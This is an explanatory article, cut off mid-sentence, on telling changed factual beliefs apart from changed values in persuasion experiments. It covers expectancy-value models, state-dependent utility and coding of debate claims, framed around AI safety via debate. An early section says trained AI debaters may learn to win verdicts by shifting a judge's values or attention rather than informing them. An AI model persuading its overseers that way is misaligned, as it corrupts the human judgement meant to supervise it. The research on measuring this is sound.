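# Separating changed factual beliefs from changed values in persuasion experiments

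## How beliefs and values combine in a judge's verdict

A persuasion experiment gives people a message or an argument and measures how their views or behaviour change. When the subject is a policy, most studies record only the policy attitude, meaning how far someone favours or opposes the policy for whatever reasons. That attitude can shift because the person's factual beliefs change, because their values change, or both. A factual belief is the probability a person gives to a claim that is true or false about the world, such as the claim that the policy will reduce crime. A value is how good or bad the person considers a principle or an outcome, such as one of the policy's effects, with the facts held fixed.

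The difference matters in practice for AI debate, a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems, the debaters, take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action. A human judge then gives a verdict on which debater gave the most true and useful information. The verdict is also used to train the debaters. The winner gets the reward, so over many debates the systems learn to argue in whatever way wins verdicts. The judge can also be an AI model weaker than the debaters, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), where debate helped human judges more reliably than it helped weaker models.

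*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) explains that supporters of debate expect it to favour honest debaters because they suppose that lies are easier to refute than truths when both sides argue as well as possible. This reasoning applies only to claims that can be true or false. When a debater gets the judge to care less about wrongful arrests, the opponent has no false statement to expose. If this tactic wins verdicts, training will reinforce it.

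On some questions, a judge's verdict is itself a factual belief, so there is little need to separate beliefs from values. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, for example, judges gave the probability that an answer was correct. But researchers have also considered debate for a wider range of questions. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) lists several that debaters might argue over, including the solution to a system of equations and which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial. Facts alone cannot settle the immigration question, because two judges who agree on every effect of both policies may still rank those effects differently.

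### A policy attitude as probabilities times values

Psychology and economics have similar formulas for how beliefs and values combine. The psychological version is the expectancy-value model, which Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen developed as an account of attitudes. For each outcome that a person associates with an action, the model multiplies the strength of the belief that the action will produce the outcome (b) by the person's evaluation of the outcome (e). The attitude A is the sum of these products:

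A = b1 × e1 + b2 × e2 + ... + bn × en

The belief term is essentially a subjective probability, as in the definition of a behavioural belief in the University of Pennsylvania's *Health Behavior and Health Education*.

La Barbera and Ajzen (2020), in *Understanding Support for European Integration Across Generations*, applied the model to voting. They asked 100 people in Italy about the advantages and disadvantages of voting for closer European integration, and kept the six outcomes mentioned most, including more job opportunities and the loss of national identity. In the main study, 441 participants rated on 7-point scales how likely each outcome was and how good or bad it would be. The researchers multiplied the two ratings for each outcome and added up the products. Among older participants, attitudes to integration helped predict voting intentions, and those attitudes were based mainly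 on beliefs about losing national identity. Because each belief score is a product, it can't show whether the people who opposed integration thought the loss more likely or minded it more, but examining the two ratings separately could.

Economists use expected utility, where a utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome, on a scale that allows trade-offs. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2019) gives the standard formula, which multiplies the utility of an act's consequence in each possible state of the world by the probability of that state, then adds the products. A person who follows the principle of maximum expected utility picks the act with the highest total. The states are mutually exclusive, whereas the outcomes in an expectancy-value sum can occur together.

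An example, to which later sections return, shows when the two formulas agree. A judge hears a debate on whether the police in a city should use facial recognition, software that matches faces in camera footage against photographs of wanted people. Two possible consequences matter to this judge: the system may cut violent crime, and it may lead the police regularly to stop innocent people. Write p1 for the probability that it cuts violent crime and p2 for the probability of regular wrongful stops. The weight w1 is the number of points of support that a certain cut in crime would add, and w2 is the number that certain wrongful stops would take away. Then:

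Support = p1 × w1 − p2 × w2

Before the debate, the judge puts p1 at 0.4 and p2 at 0.6, and both weights are 50. Support is 20 − 30 = −10, so the judge opposes the policy.

Calculating expected utility across the four possible states gives the same answer: crime falls without wrongful stops (worth +50 to the judge), wrongful stops occur without a fall in crime (−50), both occur (0), or neither does (0). If the two events are independent, the state worth +50 has probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the state worth −50 has probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the expected utility is 8 − 18 = −10. If the events tend to occur together, the probabilities of the four states change, but the total remains −10 because the judge's utilities for the two events add. The short formula would be wrong for a judge who would tolerate wrongful stops only if crime fell.

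*Multiattribute measurement models and multiattribute attitude theory test* (1975) used an analysis of variance to test whether people multiply and add as Fishbein's model assumes. It found reasonably high construct validity, meaning that the model captured fairly well what it was supposed to. People differed in how they combined attributes, though, and some may average the products instead of adding them. Suppose a judge in a debate has two considerations in favour of a policy, each with a product of 30, and a debater adds a third worth 6. A judge who adds moves from 60 to 66, while a judge who averages drops from 30 to 22, even though the new point is favourable and the judge's earlier beliefs and values have not changed.

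Multiplication also needs a sensible zero point. If researchers score evaluations from 1 to 7, a terrible outcome scores 1, and a person who comes to think it more likely ends up with a *more* favourable total. Scoring from −3 to +3 fixes this. The facial recognition example avoids the problem by using probabilities between 0 and 1 and subtracting the harm.

### Belief-based and preference-based persuasion

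In the formula, a debater can raise support by changing either the probabilities or the weights. Economists draw a related distinction for persuasion in general. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, call a model belief-based if messages change behaviour by changing what receivers believe, and preference-based if messages change behaviour independently of beliefs, as when an advertisement makes a product more enjoyable to own.

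They consider the distinction important mainly because of its implications for welfare. In a simple belief-based model with rational receivers, persuasive messages cannot make the receivers worse off, and more information tends to help them. The effects are harder to evaluate when persuasion works through emotion or a change in preferences. In a debate, for example, the new verdict may be wrong by the weights the judge held beforehand but right by the weights held afterwards, and the facts do not determine which weights to use. A change in values need not be bad, since a debater may draw attention to people whose interests the judge had overlooked.

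A change in beliefs also does not always mean that the judge has learned something. DellaVigna and Gentzkow's belief-based category includes receivers who count repeated information twice or forget that the speaker has an interest in the outcome. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore in which people estimated the number of coins in a jar that they could see only from a distance, with help from advisers who had a closer look. Everyone knew how the advisers were paid. When the advisers earned more for high estimates than for accurate ones, their advice still made people's factual beliefs less accurate, raising the estimates by 28 percent.

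DellaVigna and Gentzkow also review studies that use behaviour to tell the two kinds of persuasion apart. If advertising works by informing, it should have the most effect on people who know least. Ackerberg found this pattern for a new yogurt. One more advertisement a week had the same effect as a 10-cent price cut on households that had never bought the yogurt. The effect on experienced households was a fifth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. If messages work through preferences, content that carries no information should change behaviour too. Bertrand and colleagues varied the letters a South African lender sent to its customers and found that a picture of an attractive woman increased borrowing about as much as cutting the monthly interest rate by two percentage points.

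These tests are clever, but they support only loose inferences. A costly or polished advertisement can be a sign of a good product, and an uninformative picture can change which facts people notice, so DellaVigna and Gentzkow concede that the line between the categories blurs. Their preference-based category also covers more than value change. For example, it includes social pressure. Households that got a day's warning of a door-to-door charity collection were less often at home when the collector came. Someone who gives money to avoid an awkward moment at the door has not come to care more about the charity. Similarly, evidence that a debater won without changing the judge's beliefs would not show that the debater changed the judge's values.

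### Why verdicts alone cannot separate the two

The facial recognition judge starts with 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 50 = −10. A second judge who puts the probabilities at 0.5 and 0.75 and gives each consequence a weight of 40 would reach the same verdict, 20 − 30 = −10. The second judge is more confident that crime will fall and that wrongful stops will follow, but cares less about both. Asking each judge how much the prospect of less crime counts in the policy's favour, and how much the prospect of wrongful stops counts against it, would not reveal these differences, because both would answer 20 and 30.

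Now let the first judge hear the debate. Afterwards the prospect of less crime contributes 33 points and the prospect of wrongful stops takes away 22.5. Support has risen from −10 to 10.5, and the judge has changed sides. At least three accounts fit:

| Account | p1 | w1 | p2 | w2 | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 0.40 | 50 | 0.60 | 50 | −10 |
| After: only beliefs changed | 0.66 | 50 | 0.45 | 50 | 10.5 |
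| After: only values changed | 0.40 | 82.5 | 0.60 | 37.5 | 10.5 |
| After: both changed | 0.55 | 60 | 0.50 | 45 | 10.5 |

The debater may have changed only the judge's beliefs, by persuading the judge that the system works better and makes fewer mistakes than the judge had thought, or only the judge's values, by making the judge care more about violent crime and less about wrongful stops. An unlimited number of mixtures is also possible, because p1 and w1 can take any values that multiply to 33, and p2 and w2 any values that multiply to 22.5. If both beliefs and values changed, how much of the change to attribute to each is a separate problem that arises only after someone has measured them.

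A larger sample does not remove the ambiguity. Ten thousand judges would give a very precise estimate of the average products, but every row of the table would still fit that estimate. Most experiments measure less than the products. A rating of overall support gives only their total, and a yes-or-no verdict gives only the sign of that total. A total of 10.5 could equally come from 40 − 29.5.

The transcript of a debate is evidence of what the debaters tried to change, but it doesn't show what changed in the judge. A debater who describes a stabbing victim appears to address the weights, but a vivid story can also make violent crime seem more common. One who cites trial results from other cities appears to address the probabilities, but a list of statistics can also lead the judge to care more about crime.

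### State-dependent utility

The ambiguity in the example is a case of a general result in decision theory, which economists call the identification problem. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, sets it out for a person who chooses among acts. An act, in this setting, fixes what the person will get in each possible state of the world, as a bet does. Let μ(s) be the probability that the person gives to state s, and let u_s be the person's utility function in that state. Utility is state-dependent if the same consequence can be worth more in one state than in another. The person ranks each act f by its expected utility:

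EU(f) = sum over all states s of μ(s) × u_s(f(s))

Take any other set of probabilities, μ′(s), that gives no state a probability of zero, and rescale the utilities to match:

u′_s = [μ(s) / μ′(s)] × u_s

When μ′(s) multiplies u′_s, the new probability cancels, leaving the original term μ(s) × u_s. Every act keeps its expected utility, so every choice stays the same. Even a complete record of how the person would choose between all possible acts fits any such set of probabilities equally well. The two judges who both arrived at −10 illustrate the rescaling. Raising p1 from 0.4 to 0.5 requires multiplying w1 by 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, which lowers it from 50 to 40. Raising p2 from 0.6 to 0.75 requires the same factor.

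Tsakas gives an example in which the dependence is hard to deny. A man is paralysed by a neurological illness, and his wife does not know whether he will recover. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. With the policy, she loses $10,000 if he recovers and gains $90,000 net if he does not. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, her indifference means that she puts his chance of recovery at 90 percent. But she values money more if he recovers, because they can enjoy it together. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her in that case, the same indifference implies a chance of 75 percent, and if it is worth nine times as much, 50 percent. Her insurance decision alone therefore cannot show how likely she thinks his recovery is.

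The usual solution is to assume that utility does not depend on the state. Leonard Savage, whose theory of subjective probability relies on this assumption, admitted in a letter to Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious", but said he would live with it until something better turned up. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) also reports that some early theorists were less concerned. They thought that if two sets of beliefs and utilities predict the same choices, it makes no difference which is real. That view is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict choices, but it does not help an investor who wants a property expert's honest opinion of future house prices (Tsakas's example), or anyone who wants to know whether a debater informed the judge.

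Paying people for accuracy does not remove this ambiguity. A scoring rule is a payment formula meant to make truthful reporting of probabilities the best policy, but a person responding to one is still choosing among bets. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988; reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) compares lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes as ways to elicit probabilities. It finds that when utility is not linear in money, a person's other stakes in an event can distort the stated probability under all three. If the person has no such stakes, lotteries give the person's true probability, and the other two procedures approach it as the payments become small.

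The distortion can be large enough to matter. Suppose the facial recognition judge lives in the city and would value a prize 1.5 times as much if violent crime fell as if it did not. The experimenter uses a quadratic scoring rule that awards chances to win that prize. The judge's true p1 is 0.4, but the report that maximises expected utility is (1.5 × 0.4) / (1.5 × 0.4 + 0.6) = 0.5. An analyst who treated the report as the judge's true p1 would divide the product, 20, by 0.5 and conclude that w1 was 40, when it was 50.

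In *Identification of misreported beliefs*, Tsakas (2021) raises the same doubt about political surveys. Democrats and Republicans state very different probabilities that a given candidate will win an election. They may really disagree that much, or each side may overstate its preferred candidate's chances.

### What further data would break the tie

The obvious remedy is to ask the judge for the probabilities separately from the verdict. If the judge reports a p1 of 0.55 after the debate and the product p1 × w1 is 33, then w1 must be 60. This is much better than a verdict alone, and it may be enough for a judge with no personal stake in the city. But it requires each product as well as the probabilities. With p1 = 0.4 and p2 = 0.6, a total of −10 fits weights of 50 and 50, 80 and 70, or 20 and 30. A researcher who knows only the probabilities and the total still needs a second verdict that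 combines the same two weights in a different proportion.

Asking a judge to take stipulated facts as given can supply that verdict. If a judge who follows the formula is told to assume that the system will certainly cut violent crime and cause no wrongful stops, the judge's stated support will equal w1. Decision theorists have proposed solutions of this type. Karni and colleagues, in work that Tsakas reviews, use hypothetical preferences under probabilities that the analyst provides, and Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) let a person compare lotteries in different states. Their weakness is that they depend on imagined choices. A judge who doubts the stipulation may keep using the old probabilities without saying so.

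Tsakas's own solution still uses real bets, but on a proxy, a second uncertain fact that is connected to the original one but in which the person has no stake once the original fact is settled. One kind of proxy Tsakas suggests is the reliability of a piece of evidence, which applies to the facial recognition judge as follows.

1. The experimenter shows the judge a forecast that the system will cut violent crime, and says that there is a 50 percent chance that the forecast is pure noise.
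2. The judge bets on whether the forecast is noise, first on the supposition that crime falls and then on the supposition that it does not. Suppose the answers are 0.4 and 0.6.
3. The two answers must average out to the known 50 percent. If x is the judge's probability that crime falls after seeing the forecast, then 0.4x + 0.6(1 − x) = 0.5, so x = 0.5.
4. The probability that crime falls *and* the forecast is noise is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Dividing by the 0.5 chance of noise gives 0.4, the judge's probability of a fall in crime if the forecast is worthless. A worthless forecast teaches nothing, so this is the belief the judge held before seeing it.

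The method works because each bet takes place within a single state. If money is worth more to the judge in a safer city, it is worth more whether or not the forecast was noise, so the extra value cancels out. Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable: the researcher must still make an assumption that the data cannot fully test, but can look for a setting where it is plausible. The assumption could fail here if, for example, the judge would be angry to learn that the police had relied on a worthless forecast. The calculation also depends on the judge revising probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. Tsakas notes that researchers would need extra data to calibrate the result for people who update differently.

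A simpler check reveals only the direction of the error. Tsakas first elicits a probability with a scoring rule whose reward is a chance to win a prize, and then offers one more choice. In the election case, the choice is between two coin tosses involving the prize and a donation to the Democratic campaign, which makes a Democratic win slightly more likely. The first toss yields either both the prize and the donation or neither, while the second yields exactly one of them. People who value the prize more if the Democrat wins will choose the first toss, because they want the prize and the donation to come together, and their stated probability of a Democratic win was too high. Those who choose the second toss reported too low a probability, and those who are indifferent reported truthfully. In a debate experiment, offering this choice before and after the debate could show whether a judge's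 reports leaned towards one side, but not by how much.

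## Deciding what counts as a changed belief or a changed value

Measuring probabilities and utilities separately can show how much of a changed verdict comes from changed beliefs and how much from changed values, but only if the experimenter decides before collecting the data which changes count as which. Many answers could be classified either way, so a researcher who classifies them after seeing the results can make the same debater look informative or manipulative.

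### Final and instrumental values

A final value is something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something they want because of what it brings. Suppose a judge supports street surveillance because they believe it prevents robberies. During a debate the judge learns that it doesn't and comes to oppose it, but they still want fewer robberies and still dislike being watched. Their instrumental preference changed because a factual belief changed, so the experimenter should record a changed belief.

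Most preferences for particular things are at least partly instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks, which depends on whether the person wants warmth, a shelter or a sculpture. People can value privacy both for its own sake and instrumentally. *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* (Lin, 2021) used an experiment and a model of consumers' choices to separate their taste for privacy from the money they expected to lose if a firm used their data. The taste alone was worth an estimated $0.14 to $2.37 on average for each demographic detail, with large differences between people. The journal publisher's summary, *Study Points to the Need to Look at Privacy Decisions* (INFORMS), illustrates the instrumental part with car insurance. People may become less willing to share their driving data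 when they learn that it could raise their premiums.

The weights in the facial recognition example may also be partly instrumental. Suppose the judge gives wrongful stops a weight of 50, with 30 points because the judge minds the stops themselves and 20 because the judge thinks they discourage residents from reporting crimes. If a debater shows that residents go on reporting crimes as before, the weight falls to 30, although the judge's final values have not changed. An experimenter will record this as a value change if the list of outcomes includes only less crime and wrongful stops, but as a belief change if it also includes "residents stop reporting crimes". A sensible way to draw up the list is to ask people in a pilot study why each outcome matters to them, and to keep asking until they have no further reason to give.

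Information can also change a final value. Suppose a judge hears a true story about a man jailed for a month after a false match, and then cares more about wrongful arrests in general, even in an imaginary city where the experimenter stipulates how often they happen. The story caused this change, but it counts as a value change because the new fact about one case and the judge's earlier values don't together explain it.

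### Stigler and Becker's case for stable tastes

Some economists doubt that researchers need to assume value changes at all. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explaining any change in behaviour by prices and incomes, broadly understood. In their model, people want "commodities" that they produce for themselves from goods, time and skill, rather than the goods themselves. Someone who listens to a lot of good music becomes better at appreciating it. The person then listens more because the same amount of appreciation takes less time to produce, while the underlying taste for it stays the same. On their account, fashions change because different clothes come to provide the social distinction that people always want.

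Their account of advertising is the closest to debate. In simplified form, a household that buys a quantity x of a product gets an amount Z of the commodity it really wants:

Z = g(A) × x

Here A is the amount of advertising, and g(A) is how much of the commodity the household believes it gets from each unit of the product. The cost of one unit of the commodity is the product's price divided by g(A). Advertising that raises g lowers this cost, so the household buys more without any change in taste. The household's belief may be mistaken, so deceptive advertising still changes beliefs.

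The same approach can reinterpret the facial recognition judge's changed values as changed beliefs. In the version of the example where only values changed, the weight on less crime rose from 50 to 82.5 and the weight on wrongful stops fell from 50 to 37.5. A follower of Stigler and Becker could say that the judge always valued residents' security at 50 points per unit. On this account, the judge thought before the debate that a cut in crime would add one unit of security and that wrongful stops would take one away. After the debate, the judge thought the figures were 1.65 and 0.75. Multiplying these by 50 gives the new weights of 82.5 and 37.5, so the verdict is the same. Similar arithmetic works for any pair of weights.

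Stigler and Becker acknowledge that their thesis can't be proved directly, and defend it as useful. They complain that researchers appeal to changed tastes when their own analysis stalls. An experimenter should likewise look for a hidden belief change before recording a value change. But the experimenter can also test for such a change, by asking the judge before and after the debate how much safer residents would be if violent crime fell. If the answer hasn't changed, the security explanation fails, and its defender has to suggest another underlying outcome.

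Economists disagree on how to classify Stigler and Becker's model of advertising. DellaVigna and Gentzkow list it as preference-based, on the grounds that advertising enters the utility function directly. But Stigler and Becker wrote that advertising works by changing prices and leaves tastes unchanged.

### Bradley's three models

The philosopher Richard Bradley examined the thesis in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), which compares three models that differ in what they hold fixed. The facial recognition judge can illustrate all three. Suppose that before the debate the judge thinks a trial of the system in another city was equally likely to have succeeded or failed. The judge puts the probability that the system will cut crime at 0.66 if the trial succeeded and 0.14 if it failed, which averages to the original 0.4.

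- **Classical conditioning** explains every change of preference by new information, with fundamental beliefs and desires held fixed. The judge learns for certain that the trial succeeded, and the probability rises to 0.66.
- **Jeffrey conditioning**, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, also allows prior beliefs to change. The debate might make the judge 80 percent confident that the trial succeeded, without proving it. The probability becomes 0.8 × 0.66 + 0.2 × 0.14, or about 0.56.
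- **Generalised conditioning** allows fundamental desires to change as well. The probability might rise to 0.56 while the weight on less crime rises from 50 to 60.

In the first and third cases, the prospect of less crime contributes about 33 points of support. Stigler and Becker's approach rules out the third explanation in advance, whereas Bradley's most general model leaves it open. Bradley also argues that keeping tastes fixed can require assumptions about beliefs that are just as ad hoc as the assumptions about tastes they replace. The security example has this problem, since the only reason to suppose that the judge believes in 1.65 units of security is to keep the value at 50.

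Bradley argued in *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007) that a change of preference can be a matter of judgement and need not follow mechanically from intrinsic desires plus information. Grüne-Yanoff objects in *Preference change and conservatism* (2011) that Bradley's model is unrealistic and neglects an important mechanism of change. The model is also compatible with any verdict on whether beliefs or values changed, so an experimenter who uses it needs to measure beliefs and values separately.

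### New considerations and shifts of attention

*Preference Change*, by Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, points out that most models of rational action assume all the possible states and actions are defined in advance. But a debater can raise a possibility that has never occurred to the judge. Suppose the judge has considered only that violent crime falls (0.4) or stays the same (0.6). A debater suggests that crime might move to neighbouring towns, and the judge gives this a probability of 0.2. Under reverse Bayesianism, a principle that *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) attributes to Karni and Vierø, the ratio between the old probabilities should stay the same, so they become 0.32 and 0.48. The judge's probability that crime falls has dropped by 0.08, although the judge has seen no evidence against it.

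Real judges may not follow this rule. *Unforeseen Evidence* notes that becoming aware of a possibility can itself be informative, and that people may have taken in other information by the time anyone asks for their beliefs. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) similarly notes that a disclosure can both inform people and make them aware of more possibilities, with subtle effects on belief and behaviour. In a debate, the speaker also chooses which possibilities to mention, and *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) discusses the objection that reverse Bayesianism may not suit such strategic settings. A judge might infer that a debater who talks only about displaced crime has no better argument.

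The theory doesn't show that values stay the same either, since one of its key axioms is that attitudes to risk do not change as awareness grows. An experimenter can check whether values changed by asking a second group, who have not heard the debate, how bad displaced crime would be. If their answers match the judges' answers after the debate, the debate probably gave the judges a new belief about something they would have minded anyway. If the judges think displaced crime is much worse than the second group does, the debate probably changed their values too. Asking the judges beforehand would not work, because the question would make them aware of the possibility.

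A debate can also shift the judge's attention among considerations that the judge already knows and cares about. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, describe options by their positions on several dimensions, only some of which motivate a person at a given time. A voter may know where the parties stand on religion and still choose only by their economic policies. If S is the set of dimensions that currently motivate the person, the utility of option x is:

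u(x) = sum over all dimensions j in S of v_j(x_j)

Here x_j is the option's position on dimension j, and v_j is the value the person gives that position. When S changes, preferences can change while every belief and every v_j stays the same. Dietrich and List argue that this differs from learning, partly because a dimension can lose influence as well as gain it. Someone who grows rich may stop caring about how policies affect the poor without forgetting anything about poverty.

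Suppose a debater talks so vividly about stabbings that the facial recognition judge stops thinking about wrongful stops. Support rises from −10 to 0.4 × 50 = 20, although the judge's probabilities and values haven't changed. Framing studies measure something similar when they ask how important a belief is to someone's opinion. Asking about wrongful stops brings them back to mind, so the experimenter should ask for the verdict first, then for ratings of every consideration, and then for the verdict again. If support falls back to −10 and the ratings match those from before the debate, the best explanation is a shift of attention, and the experimenter should not record a changed belief or a changed value.

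### Words that describe and evaluate

Some words, which philosophers call thick terms, both describe and evaluate. Someone who calls a police stop "cruel" is condemning it and also making a claim about what happened, perhaps that officers knowingly caused serious distress. A judge who starts calling police stops cruel may have learned that officers handcuff people in front of their children, or may have known this all along and only now come to think it wrong.

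The experimenter can usually split a claim such as "the police are cruel" into two questions, one about how often officers handcuff people in front of their children and one about how bad it is when they do. But some philosophers doubt that a neutral description can capture everything "cruel" covers, because people need to share the attitude behind the word to know which new cases it applies to. If the judge starts using the word differently but answers both questions as before, the experimenter should code the change as unclear.

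### Moral claims that may be beliefs

Suppose a judge's confidence that "it is wrong to scan the faces of people who are not suspected of anything" rises from 30 to 80 percent during a debate. Philosophers would disagree about how to classify this change. *Cognitivists* hold that moral judgements are beliefs, so they would code it as a changed belief. Many of them think such beliefs can be true, in which case the debater may have taught the judge something. *Non-cognitivists* hold that moral judgements express attitudes such as disapproval, so they would code it as a changed value and treat the percentage as a sign of how strong or settled the disapproval is. Some *subjectivists* take "wrong" to mean roughly that something conflicts with the speaker's own considered desires, so they would say the judge has changed a belief about what they want.

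A good argument for cognitivism is that people talk about moral claims much as they do about factual ones, giving reasons for them, worrying about being mistaken and trying to remove contradictions. Non-cognitivists can reply that moral judgements seem to motivate people directly, whereas a belief about crime rates motivates them only when combined with a desire.

Decision theorists have asked whether beliefs about what is good could do the work of desires. The philosopher David Lewis argued that they could not. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) reconstructs the argument, which can be applied to facial recognition:

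1. Let A be the claim that the city adopts the system, and G the claim that adopting it would be good. Suppose that a rational judge's desire for A, on a scale from 0 to 1, always equals the probability of G.
2. Lewis assumes that learning that A is true does not change how desirable it is. The probability of G must then be the same whether or not the judge has learned A.
3. Suppose A and G each have a probability of 0.5 and are independent. The judge then learns that at least one of them is true. The probability of G rises to 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67, but the probability of G given A is still 0.5.
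4. The two probabilities should be equal and are not, so a judge who updates rationally cannot keep desires and beliefs about goodness matched.

*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* rejects the second step. In the version of decision theory that Lewis used, desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and something the judge already knows isn't news. The paper refutes the simplest version of the idea on other grounds, but shows that a rational person's desires can match their *expectations* of how good things are, and argues that both sides of the dispute about moral motivation could accept this. The experimenter therefore can't use decision theory to decide which code to use.

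In an experiment on debate, it makes sense to code only claims about non-moral facts as "factual beliefs" and to code moral claims as values, with a separate mark. Whichever theory of morality is correct, an opponent can use data to challenge a claim about crime rates in a way that they can't challenge a purely moral claim. A cognitivist could fairly object that this puts a debater who taught the judge a moral truth in the same category as one who played on the judge's prejudices. Because the moral claims are marked separately, readers can recode them as beliefs and see whether the conclusion changes.

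### A coding procedure

Researchers have tried to sort persuasive messages by content before. DellaVigna and Gentzkow cite an estimate by Resnik and Stern that only half of television advertisements are informative. But Stigler and Becker warn that any distinction between persuasive and informative advertising must concern its purpose or effect, since a plain fact can be highly persuasive, such as an accurate offer to sell a genuine dollar bill for ten cents. So besides coding the transcript, the experimenter needs to ask the judge about the coded claims before and after the debate or, for new considerations, compare the judge with people who did not hear the debate.

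1. Break the debate into single claims and list them. Leave out the proposition under debate, because the judge's view of it is what the experiment is trying to explain.
2. Ask of each claim whether two people who agreed on all the non-moral facts could still disagree about it. If they could not, code it as factual, even if nobody yet knows the answer. If they could, code it as a value claim. Split mixed claims where possible.
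3. Have two coders work independently, without knowing who won the debate.
4. Report the claims that remain unclear as a third category.

| Claim | Could people who agree on the non-moral facts disagree? | Code |
|---|---|---|
| The system cut violent crime in other cities | No | Factual |
| Wrongful stops are common | Only about what counts as "common" | Factual, once restated as a rate |
| The stops are cruel | In part | Split, or unclear |
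| Freedom from wrongful stops matters more than a small fall in crime | Yes | Value |
| Scanning people without suspicion is wrong | Yes | Value, marked as moral |

Suppose two coders classify 40 claims and agree on 32, or 80 percent. If the first coder marks 22 claims as factual, 12 as value claims and 6 as unclear, and the second marks 20, 14 and 6, they would agree on about 40 percent by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. Here it is (0.80 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.67, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

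Suppose the 32 agreed claims consist of 18 factual claims, 10 value claims and 4 that both coders found unclear. Adding the 8 disagreements to the unclear category brings it to 12 claims, or 30 percent of all 40. The factual share of the debate could then be anywhere from 45 percent, if none of the unclear claims are factual, to 75 percent, if all of them are.

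## Measuring factual beliefs before and after a debate

Once coders have separated a debate's factual claims from its value claims, the experimenter needs to find out how likely the judge thought the factual claims were before and after the debate. Errors in measuring these probabilities also distort the estimate of values, because the experimenter calculates each weight from a reported probability.

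In *Information Exposure and Belief Manipulation in Survey Experiments*, Li and Gulotty point out that researchers who use information to change a belief have to assume that people take the information in and that the belief then changes as intended. Survey experiments often do not address either assumption, so they suggest measuring both after the treatment.

### Which propositions to ask about

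A debate can contain dozens of factual claims, and few judges will have the patience to rate them all twice, so researchers have to choose which ones to measure. The claims that the debaters spent the most time on may not be the ones the judge's view depends on. Patrick Liu, Yamil Velez and Scott Clifford call a belief *focal* if a person describes it as central to their attitude, and *distal* if it is relevant to the attitude but the person did not mention it.

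*When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) compares focal and distal beliefs in two large online experiments. A large language model first drew out an issue attitude that each participant held deeply, along with the focal belief behind it. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to read a counterargument written by the model against their focal belief, read one against a distal belief, or receive a placebo. The counterarguments weakened both kinds of belief, but those aimed at focal beliefs changed attitudes more, and the change lasted longer. Liu reports that the effects on beliefs persisted after ten days.

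The result helps explain why fact-checks reliably correct beliefs but barely change attitudes. A distal belief has a small weight in the formula for support. If a debater raises a probability by 0.2, support rises by 10 points when the weight is 50 but by only 1 point when it is 5. An experimenter who asked only about distal beliefs would see large changes in belief but little change in the verdict, and might wrongly conclude that the judge does not care about facts.

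Leaving out a focal belief causes a more serious error. Suppose a judge has the usual views about crime and wrongful stops, but also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the police will use the system to track protesters, and gives this a weight of 40. The judge's support is 20 − 30 − 20 = −30. During the debate, the judge learns that a city law forbids this use and lowers the probability to 10 percent, which raises support by 16 points, to −14. If the experimenter asked only about crime and wrongful stops, the judge's answers will be the same before and after the debate, and the 16 points will look like a change in values even though the debater only informed the judge.

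An unexplained change in the verdict is therefore weak evidence of a value change. If direct measures of the judge's values have not changed either, the experimenter has probably missed a belief or a shift of attention. A good way to find focal beliefs is to ask judges to explain their view in their own words before the debate, as Liu and colleagues did. This will not find considerations that the debate introduces, so the experimenter should also ask afterwards what changed the judge's mind, and ask later judges about any new factual claims. People may not know their own reasons very well, but arguments against focal beliefs have a larger effect, which suggests that people's accounts are informative.

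### Probability or agreement

Surveys often ask how strongly people agree with a statement, such as "wrongful stops are a serious problem". A judge might move from "agree" to "strongly agree" because they now expect more wrongful stops or because they mind them more. The experimenter would record a changed belief in both cases. A better question includes a quantity and a threshold: "How likely is it, from 0 to 100 percent, that the police would wrongly stop more than 200 people in the first year?" If agreement with the vague statement rises while the answer to the precise question stays the same, the change probably concerns values or the meaning of "serious".

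Probabilities also fit directly into the formula, whereas it is unclear what probability "somewhat agree" represents. They also show changes that a true-or-false question misses, such as when a judge moves from 55 to 90 percent without changing sides. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that detailed AI answers expressed with medium confidence were associated with the largest overall changes in belief, while highly confident answers led to fewer reversals of stance.

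Many people find it hard to state their beliefs as probabilities, and some say "50 percent" when they mean that they have no idea. Too many answers of exactly 50 are a sign of this. A separate "don't know" option helps, as does a practice question with a known answer, such as the chance of drawing a red ball from a bag with three red balls and seven blue ones.

### Paying for accuracy

Researchers often pay people for accurate answers to give them a reason to think carefully and report honestly. A common payment formula is the binarized quadratic scoring rule. The judge reports a probability r, from 0 to 100, that a claim is true. R is 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 if it turns out to be false. The judge then wins a fixed prize with probability

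w = 1 − (R − r/100)²

A judge who reports 80 has a 1 − 0.2² = 96 percent chance of the prize if the claim is true and a 1 − 0.8² = 36 percent chance if it is false. For a judge who really believes that the claim is 80 percent likely, the overall chance is 0.8 × 96 + 0.2 × 36 = 84 percent. No other report does as well:

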